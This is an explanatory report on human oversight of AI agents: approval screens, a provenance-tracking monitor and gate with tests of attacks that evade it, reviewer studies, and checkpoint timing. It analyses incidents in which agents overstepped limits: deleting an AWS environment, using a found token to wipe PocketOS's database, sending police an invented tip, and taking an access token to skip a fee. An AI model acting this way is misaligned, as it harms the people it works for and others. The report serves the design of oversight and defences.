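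| Keep every claim checkable | The reviewer can open the logged events behind the statement, and any gaps in the record appear as gaps |

The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation. The reviewer has to compare the consequence with the rule.

These principles would also improve the refund screen in the online shop, where an employee approves a $90 refund on day 12 although the shop sent the customer a new kettle on day 3. The screen could help the employee catch this by stating the combined consequence, that the shop is about to pay $90 to someone who already has a replacement. To do this, the software would need access to the warehouse's records as well as the agent's. Checking whether the action has changed since the review would not catch the problem, because the amount and the customer are still the same.

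### Tracking where a file's contents came from

The consequence statement depends on a reliable record. In this design, a recorder outside the agent logs each action with its actual details and effects, and never uses the agent's own account. A second component tracks which files came from which. When the agent reads several files and writes a new one, the new file inherits the sources of all of them. If L stands for the set of sources behind a file, the rule is:

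L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

The tracker keeps a file on the list even if the agent opened it without using it, so that a sensitive source can't drop out of the record. Knowing a file's sources isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor, which applies the user's rule, therefore also has to check how the agent produced the file, for example whether it added up the rows or copied them.

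Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "unknown" if the record is incomplete for that action. If the record is complete, the verdict is "violation" when the expected effect breaks the user's rule and "allowed" when it doesn't. Without "unknown", designers would have to treat missing evidence as either permission or a violation.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

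To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions. Each person judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's rule. The first version was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's rule and a full log in time order. The fourth was the new screen, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

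| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Assembled consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the facts. Going from the plain prompt to the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and going from the log to a layout that assembled the consequence for reviewers reduced them by another 8.3. After statistical adjustment, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the new layout may have made no difference to how many unsafe requests people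 approved. It probably saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

The new screen showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey a long chain. However, that 23% is close to the overall rate at which people approved unsafe requests on the new screen. The log's result was the unusual one, because people using it approved a smaller share of unsafe requests here than elsewhere. With only 30 decisions, that difference could easily be chance.

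Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers made errors at the study's rates, with the plain prompt they would let through five or six unsafe requests, refuse about 80 harmless ones and spend four and a half hours at the median speed. With the new screen, they would let through two or three, refuse about 140 harmless ones and spend just over nine hours. The extra refusals and time are worthwhile when the action sends confidential data outside the company, but not for routine file edits. With either screen, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of unsafe requests than they did in the study, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare.

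### The same monitor as an execution gate

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested it as an execution gate on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 24 pairs of tasks, each with one version that contained an attack and one that didn't, and ran each version five times per model. The gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

With Llama, the gate reduced unsafe effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With Qwen, unsafe effects fell from 58 to 7 and completed tasks from 110 to 106. In the runs without the gate, the software approved every request, so the comparison shows how much the gate adds to a reviewer who refuses nothing. It would add less to an attentive reviewer, although the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment came fairly close to approving everything.

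The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. The full version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the links between files it caught 48, and without any record of earlier steps it caught 16. When it flagged sensitive actions in general instead of applying the user's rule, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A gate therefore needs the user's specific prohibitions, which a general list of risky commands can't supply.

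The gate works much less well when the record is incomplete. With part of the record missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77% because the gate also blocks unknowns. Many companies would have incomplete records, since their agents use outside services that don't report everything they do. An attack strategy written in advance to evade the monitor reduced its catches to 60 of 80, and a real attacker could keep adjusting their strategy.

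Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with an explanation of what is missing, instead of blocking them. They haven't tested this, but their other results give a rough idea of the workload. In a test on 240 scripted requests, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless requests. At those rates, if 10 requests in 1,000 were violations, a person would see about 17 of the 1,000. The monitor would wrongly block about 40 harmless requests and allow fewer than one violation. At 33 seconds each, the 17 decisions would take about nine minutes, but they would be harder than the decisions in the study because the reviewer would be missing part of the evidence.

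### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads reviewers

Many agents list or summarize their steps for reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of such displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web while a person supervises.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common failure, which six participants encountered, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

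The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took the longest to review. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty.

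Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A summary of the aquarium task might read: find the price list, look up a price for each family member, multiply by four visits and compare with the passes. A reviewer would agree with this plan because most people would do the same, but the agent guessed one of the prices when carrying it out. The flowchart could look the same for a correct answer. A sensible plan is good evidence that the agent understood the task, but it does little to show that none of the numbers were made up.

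The third study compared the standard display with one that combined the checklist with links to the relevant screenshots and steps. Each participant judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each display. Correct judgments rose from 35 out of 48 with the standard display to 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The improvement came from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard display. When participants did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, although the interval for this difference includes zero.

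The new display also changed how confident people were, on a scale from 1 to 7. With the standard display, their ratings averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a manager could have used the ratings to choose which answers to check again. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so the ratings were no longer useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. But people accepted only eleven wrong answers with each display, so the true increase in their confidence when accepting wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

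The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. They had based the marks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark. Reviewers therefore saw the agent's claim twice, and the second time it looked like the result of a check. This is an extreme form of correlated misses, because the supposed check has no source of its own. Hossain and colleagues' recorder avoids this fault, but a wrong consequence statement could be just as persuasive, and they acknowledge that someone still needs to test whether reviewers would notice one.

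### Evidence against the answer, and evidence from another source

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people who can't verify an answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates an AI model's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. They tested five versions of the display, with 25 people each.

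People who saw only the answer accepted it 54% of the time when it was wrong. Adding an argument for the answer raised this rate to 58%, while adding arguments for and against lowered it to 47%. These differences are small, and each figure rests on only about 100 judgments. Showing both sides also raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 68%, so it didn't simply make people more suspicious.

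Palod and colleagues' results only weakly support their further conclusion that showing the model's full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. People who saw the reasoning accepted 54% of wrong answers, the same as people who saw no explanation, and 75% of right ones. They were as accurate overall as the two-sided group. The stronger evidence of false trust is that when people rated the reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct.

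A display of the process can help if it lets people check the work as well as follow it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, a tool that turns an agent's finished work into a diagram. The reviewer can open any step to see its input and output, and can run it again. In a study with 20 regular users of AI agents, people correctly judged the work in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

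The Magentic-UI study involved different errors, which may explain why flowcharts did poorly there. In one of Trace2Flow's tasks, the agent should have sorted books into three spreadsheets but filled only two. The diagram had a missing branch, and all five people who saw it judged the work correctly. In another task, the agent accepted a job candidate's fictional home town as a place in Europe. This mistake was inside a step that looked normal, and the diagram helped much less. With it, 3 of 6 people judged the work correctly, compared with 2 of 6 without it. A guessed aquarium price is the same kind of error.

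How people used the diagram also mattered. Those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the final spreadsheet, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output did so in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the diagram both failed. This may be partly because more careful people were more likely to compare sources. Every piece of work in the study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

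An approval screen could encourage this kind of comparison by putting the user's rule next to the relevant evidence, as the invoice screen does. For the aquarium task, it could show the youth price beside the part of the website it came from, or mark the price as an estimate if there was no such source.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

The invoice agent should ask for approval just before it sends the file. The timing is harder to choose for a long task with no single, obviously risky step. Checking every step takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, but an early mistake that nobody notices until the end can ruin the work that follows.

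In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Participants usually looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The most common fault was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action itself. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9. Such mismatches are another reason for a prompt to take its details from a separate record.

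Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there on has three parts:

- the time to make the check after step j
- the expected time to finish from step j, multiplied by the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct
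- for each step m where the first error could be, the probability of that error multiplied by the time it would cost.

The work caused by an error at step m includes inspecting steps i + 1 to m one at a time, explaining the correction, redoing steps m to j, and finishing the task from step m − 1 with further checks. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint for every starting point. Steps can have different error rates, so the model can place more checks around steps that often fail.

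A simplified example shows the trade-off. An agent carries out 12 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 5% chance of an error. A check takes half a minute and always finds an error if there is one. The agent then redoes the whole block of steps since the last check, this time correctly. If the user checks after every k steps, the expected extra time in minutes is:

0.5 × (12 / k) + 12 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

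The first term is the time spent on checks, and the second is the expected time spent redoing work.

| Check after every | Number of checks | Minutes checking | Expected minutes redoing | Total extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 12 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 steps | 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 steps | 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 steps | 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 6 steps | 2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
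| 12 steps (only at the end) | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Checking every step is slightly worse than checking only at the end, and checking every three or four steps is much better than either. Small departures from the best interval make little difference, so a check can be moved to where it is most useful. Suppose step 5 sends an email. With checks after steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, the email goes out before anyone has reviewed step 4. Checking after steps 4, 8 and 12 takes about one second longer on average and puts a review immediately before the email. However, the assumption that steps can be repeated harmlessly fails here, because repeating steps 5 to 8 would send the email again. The user would also want to see the email itself before it goes out.

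More reliable agents need fewer checks. If the error rate per step falls to 1%, the best choice in this example is to check halfway and at the end, which adds 1.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for checking only at the end. The halfway check saves only about ten seconds, so the main reason to keep it would be to prevent harm.

### The experiment on timing

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end in an experiment with 48 people. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time fell 13.5% with the intermediate checks, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. Checking took more time in total, but each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to consider.

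Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle. They increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end, because by then the user had already made several checks without finding an error.

The 13.5% figure probably overstates the average saving in ordinary use. All the trials in the comparison contained an error, and in an error-free task, extra checks only take time. The schedules were also based on 7% to 12.5% of steps going wrong, a rate at which only about a third of tasks would finish without an error. The best current agents are more reliable than that on many routine tasks, so the model's schedules for them would include fewer checks.

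A larger problem is the model's assumption that people always recognise an error when they check. Even in the initial observations by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Frequent checks may also make people less attentive, as happens when repeated permission prompts cause approval fatigue. The model's schedule could therefore save time in theory but let errors through several checks in a row.

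The model also accounts only for time. Deleting the wrong file might take two seconds and be impossible to undo, but the model treats it like any other step the agent can repeat. Zhou and colleagues propose adding money and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent is.

### What current agents let users decide

Some products already match the kind of supervision to the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator agent. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for approval or return control to a person, who can change the details of the action before it runs. In the invoice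 example, this would let a reviewer replace the attachment with a file of totals instead of only accepting or refusing the email. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a third choice like this.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic review that users could barely see or control. The paper also examined 21 proposals from researchers and developers for letting users set their own permissions. Many of these required little effort from the user, expressed the rules in a precise form, or enforced them with ordinary software instead of another AI model, but none fully achieved all three.

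An approval screen may not appear even when the user has chosen to approve actions. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" for an email tool, and Claude created a draft without asking for approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they couldn't require a prompt every time. The product has probably changed since then. Anyone who relies on such a setting can test it with a harmless action, such as drafting an email to themselves.

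## Agents that changed production systems: AWS, PocketOS and a police tip line

An approval prompt can stop an action only if the action is submitted for approval. In three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents acted on live systems without anyone first approving the specific action, as far as the published accounts show. One agent deleted part of an Amazon service, one deleted a small company's database, and one sent the police an invented tip about a murder. The amount of harm depended on whose authority the agent was using, how far that authority extended, and whether anyone could notice the action and undo it.

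### The AWS interruption and Amazon's reply

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data on which a service runs. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

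Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The company said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

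The Financial Times described a second incident, involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December interruption also differ less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", acknowledging that one was involved, and did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. A "misconfigured role" and an agent with too many of an engineer's permissions probably describe the same setup. Both sides have reasons to slant the story, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, some of whom criticized how the company used Kiro.

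The main disagreement is over whether it matters that an AI tool made the change. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The role's permissions did allow that, but this doesn't show how likely the deletion was. An engineer fixing a fault in a live service would seldom delete the whole environment and start again, so a role with too much access can go unnoticed for a long time until an agent uses it. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its rebuttal gives no error rates for work done with or without them, so the question remains open.

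### How an agent gets around a two-person rule

A two-person rule requires one person to propose a change and another to approve it. Software usually enforces the rule by comparing accounts, which works as long as each account stands for one person. An agent running under an engineer's account inherits all of the engineer's authority, including permission to do things the company allows only because it trusts that engineer's judgment.

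Suppose Ana starts an agent and Ben is her colleague. The table shows who actually judges a change under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accounts the software sees | People who judged the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Ana's account, and her role needs no second approval | Ana | None, if she lets it run |
| The agent proposes a change from its own account, and Ana approves it | Agent and Ana | Ana |
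| Ben proposes a change, and the agent approves it from Ana's account | Ben and Ana | Ben |
| The agent proposes a change from its own account, Ana checks it and Ben approves it | Agent and Ben | Ana and Ben |

The December interruption resembles the case where Ana's role needs no second approval. That exemption might be reasonable for an experienced engineer who fixes urgent faults at night, but the company never decided to extend it to an agent. The case where Ana approves her own agent's proposal is easier to overlook, because the log shows two accounts and appears to satisfy the rule even though only one person has looked at the change.

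Giving Kiro its own account, separate from the engineer's, is the change most likely to have prevented the AWS interruption. A mistake in the engineer's role would then not have reached the agent, and any change Kiro proposed to a live system would have needed approval from someone other than the engineer who started it. Stripe does something similar with refunds that agents request. Correcting the engineer's role might also have worked, but nobody has published what the role was supposed to allow.

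Someone has to create the extra accounts, decide what each can do and close them when the work ends. Work also stops whenever the agent lacks access that its engineer has, which tempts the engineer to lend it their own account. The temptation is probably stronger where managers want heavy use of the tool, and Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

Amazon's remedy included "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague reviews every change or that a colleague reviews an engineer's request for access. Only reviewing every change would have required a second person to check the deletion before it happened. If a team makes 40 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing takes almost seven hours of engineers' time a day. Urgent repairs also have to wait for a reviewer, so companies tend to keep an emergency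 route around the rule. An agent shouldn't have access to that route.

Peer review would probably have worked better here than in many cases where people approve things without checking, because a colleague needs little background to question a plan to delete and recreate a live environment. The same colleague might miss a destructive step hidden in a long script.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found that a key or password didn't match the one the system required. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at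 Railway, the company's hosting provider.

The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single delete command to the API through which programs control Railway's services. The API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database. The deletion also removed the backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

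On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed in a post dated 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

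Crane presents the agent's later explanation as a confession. In it, the agent says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this is weak evidence of what caused the action. The safety rule that the agent quoted is more useful. It prohibits destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion even though its intention clearly did.

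### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post published after the recovery. Crane wrote during the outage and had already contacted lawyers.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Every token has full power over the account, and customers have requested narrower ones for years | Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
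| Backups | Railway kept them in the volume they were meant to protect, so they went with it | Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | Railway couldn't say after more than 30 hours whether it was possible | Railway restored all the data |
| Railway's connection for AI agents | It uses the same unsafe permissions | It uses short-lived tokens, limited to projects the customer selects |

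Crane's claim about tokens goes too far, because Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. But he needed a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on the type of operation when describing the narrower tokens. A token for the production environment might therefore have allowed both managing the live website's domains and deleting its database. A token limited to staging would have protected production but could not have been used to manage the live domains.

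The backup dispute has a similar explanation. Crane had good reason to believe the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation, which he quotes, warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway had further copies that customers couldn't see, so Crane couldn't take them into account when deciding what to do on Saturday morning. If he had known that a full recovery was likely, he might have put less effort into rebuilding records and more into temporary arrangements for people collecting cars.

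PocketOS was also partly to blame. Computing reports that many people on X criticised the company for its setup. An agent working on staging could read a file with a token for the live system, and the company's newest usable backup outside Railway's control was three months old. PocketOS could have fixed both problems without waiting for Railway, though neither excuses the missing confirmation step.

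### Why only the dashboard had an undo

Railway kept a volume for 48 hours after a customer deleted it through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, but erased it immediately if the deletion came through the API. Abdelwahab explains that scripts for testing and releasing software had long relied on the API to carry out any command from a caller with a valid token.

This difference made some sense when people used the dashboard and scripts used the API. People sometimes click the wrong button, so the dashboard gave them time to change their minds. A script that creates a test database and removes it ten minutes later doesn't need that delay, and an engineer has usually tested the script before it runs. A coding agent composes a command on the spot, as a person would, but can send it through the API, which was built for tested scripts.

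The gap may have surprised even Railway's management. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay and now delays the deletion of backups too. It plans to make each token's scope clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own server for AI tools, and claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database. Railway also still offers account-wide tokens, so an agent that finds one in a file can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent did.

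### The price of being able to undo a deletion

Delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS more than any other change. Even if the agent had still misread the task, found the token and sent the same command, Crane could have restored the volume himself within minutes of noticing. To see the need for a delay, Railway only had to expect that someone would eventually delete the wrong volume, for whatever reason.

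Delaying deletion requires more storage. If a company creates and deletes 50 ten-gigabyte test databases a day, a 48-hour delay means keeping about 100 deleted databases, or 1,000 gigabytes, at any time. A customer may also need to erase data quickly, for example after storing someone's medical records by mistake. The provider can offer immediate erasure for such cases, but should require a credential that agents can't reach, so that an agent trying to free up space can't skip the delay.

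Forty-eight hours can also be too short. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday. PocketOS would have noticed in time because its customers work on Saturdays, but an office might not miss its accounts database until Monday. The delay also protects only against deletion. It would not help if an agent overwrote every booking with the wrong date, because the volume would still exist.

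Independent backups cover that case as well. With a nightly copy at a different company, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings, instead of the three months that were missing until Railway recovered the data. The copy adds a second storage bill and another place from which customers' details could leak. Someone also has to practise restoring it, because otherwise a faulty backup may go unnoticed until it is needed. The key to the copy must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could delete the copy along with the original.

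Narrow permission scope would have prevented the deletion if Railway had offered a token for domain changes only. Narrow tokens mostly add administrative work. A company that replaces one account-wide token with 15 narrow ones, for five tasks in three environments, and renews each every three months has 60 renewals a year. Forgetting one can stop a release, so a busy founder might understandably choose one token that always works.

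### An invented witness in Philadelphia

Once someone else has received a message, a backup or an undo button cannot retrieve it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information on open homicide cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

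Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers this and other incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant passages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

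Claude's test instructions were never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. As at PocketOS, the written rule failed to cover an action its authors would surely have wanted to prevent. People who write such rules tend to think of damage to computers rather than harms such as a false statement to the police.

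Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That describes some incidents well, such as one in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Persistence fits the police tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic's more specific explanation of the tip is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". If so, training the model to stop at obstacles may not prevent a repeat. The police form also had no way to mark the text as an example, so it arrived as a witness statement.

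### Eighty-one days until the police knew

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new monitoring of its evaluations | 44 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a search of 481 million transcripts | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |

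The police date the notification to 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police did not know about the tip until they were notified, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had been treated as spam and never forwarded.

Most of the delay came from how Anthropic checked its evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but it is likely to miss a single harmful message. A company that reads 1% of its transcripts has a 1% chance of reading the one that contains that message.

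The monitoring that Anthropic described on 31 August might not have caught the tip either, because the Haiku test was meant to use the internet. The monitoring checks for a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, and blocks those actions before they run.

The September search also had a different aim, which was to find cases like four earlier ones in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. It found no other cases as severe. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wider review began with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk ones, such as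 the test on random websites, until last. That order was sensible for finding break-ins, but a test that sends an agent to arbitrary live websites can affect people outside the company even if nobody expects it to attack anything.

The last nine days are harder to justify. Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, but did not tell the police until, in its words, "our technical review was complete". A short message with the tip's date, website and wording would have let the police find and disregard it. The explanation could have come later. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

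Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the incidents as minimal. Novaknown objects that in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of a spam filter, not anything Anthropic had built. The objection is fair, but the filter was not the only protection. The police would have vetted the tip before acting on it, and an anonymous sighting with no description would have given detectives little to pursue. A made-up tip that included a name or a number plate could have wasted much more of their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

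### Watching what leaves the test

Monitoring outside effects would have been the most reliable way to limit the harm from the police tip. Anthropic could have recorded every form its agents submitted to another organisation's website and had someone read the list the next morning. That would have cut the 72 days to about one. Preventing the tip would have required narrowing the test agent's scope, for example with a network rule that let it read pages but blocked submissions except to websites Anthropic controlled.

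Blocking form submissions would have made the test less informative. Many websites use forms for harmless things such as searching a catalogue, and an agent that can't submit forms can't complete many ordinary tasks. Anthropic has now gone further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. In the meantime, it has to build imitation websites or do without that kind of test. In testing, its new tools blocked all the incidents in the report, but Anthropic built them with those incidents in mind, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch a new one.

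Monitoring takes a lot of work at this scale. If Claude had passed 0.1% of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts to people, they would have had 9,200 to read, which would take about 770 hours at five minutes each. A log limited to outside submissions would probably be much shorter. People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

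### Comparing the remedies across the incidents

The table estimates what each remedy would have done in each incident. These are judgments from the published accounts, since nobody has tested them.

| Change | AWS | PocketOS | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Prevents it, if the role excludes deletion | Prevents it, if the token covers only domains | Prevents it, if the agent can't submit forms |
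| Separate agent identity | Prevents it, if the agent's changes need a second person | Little effect, because the agent used a token it found | Little effect |
| Staged changes | Likely prevents it | Prevents it only if the API stages changes too | Likely prevents it |
| Delayed deletion | Probably shortens the interruption | Reduces the loss to a brief interruption | No effect |
| Independent backups | May speed up rebuilding | Limits the loss to the time since the last copy | No effect |
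| Monitoring of outside effects | Little effect, because an outage is soon obvious | Little effect, because the deletion took seconds | Shortens the delay to about a day |

Narrower permissions could have prevented all three incidents, but each needed a different restriction, and someone would have had to think of it beforehand. It's easy to see now that a token for web domains shouldn't be able to delete databases, or that a test agent shouldn't be able to write to the police. Delayed deletion helps in fewer cases but takes less foresight, because it works whatever caused the mistake.

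An agent prepares a staged change, but the change takes effect only when someone releases it. Railway's dashboard already works this way for many settings. The customer sees a list of proposed changes and can discard any of them before release. The PocketOS agent bypassed this list by using the API, so staging has to apply to every route into a system.

An agent also can't rely on other people's websites to ask for confirmation before its actions take effect. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted them, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". Novaknown, citing press reports, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. A test system could hold such forms on Anthropic's side until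 a person approved their submission, so that safety wouldn't depend on the website's design.

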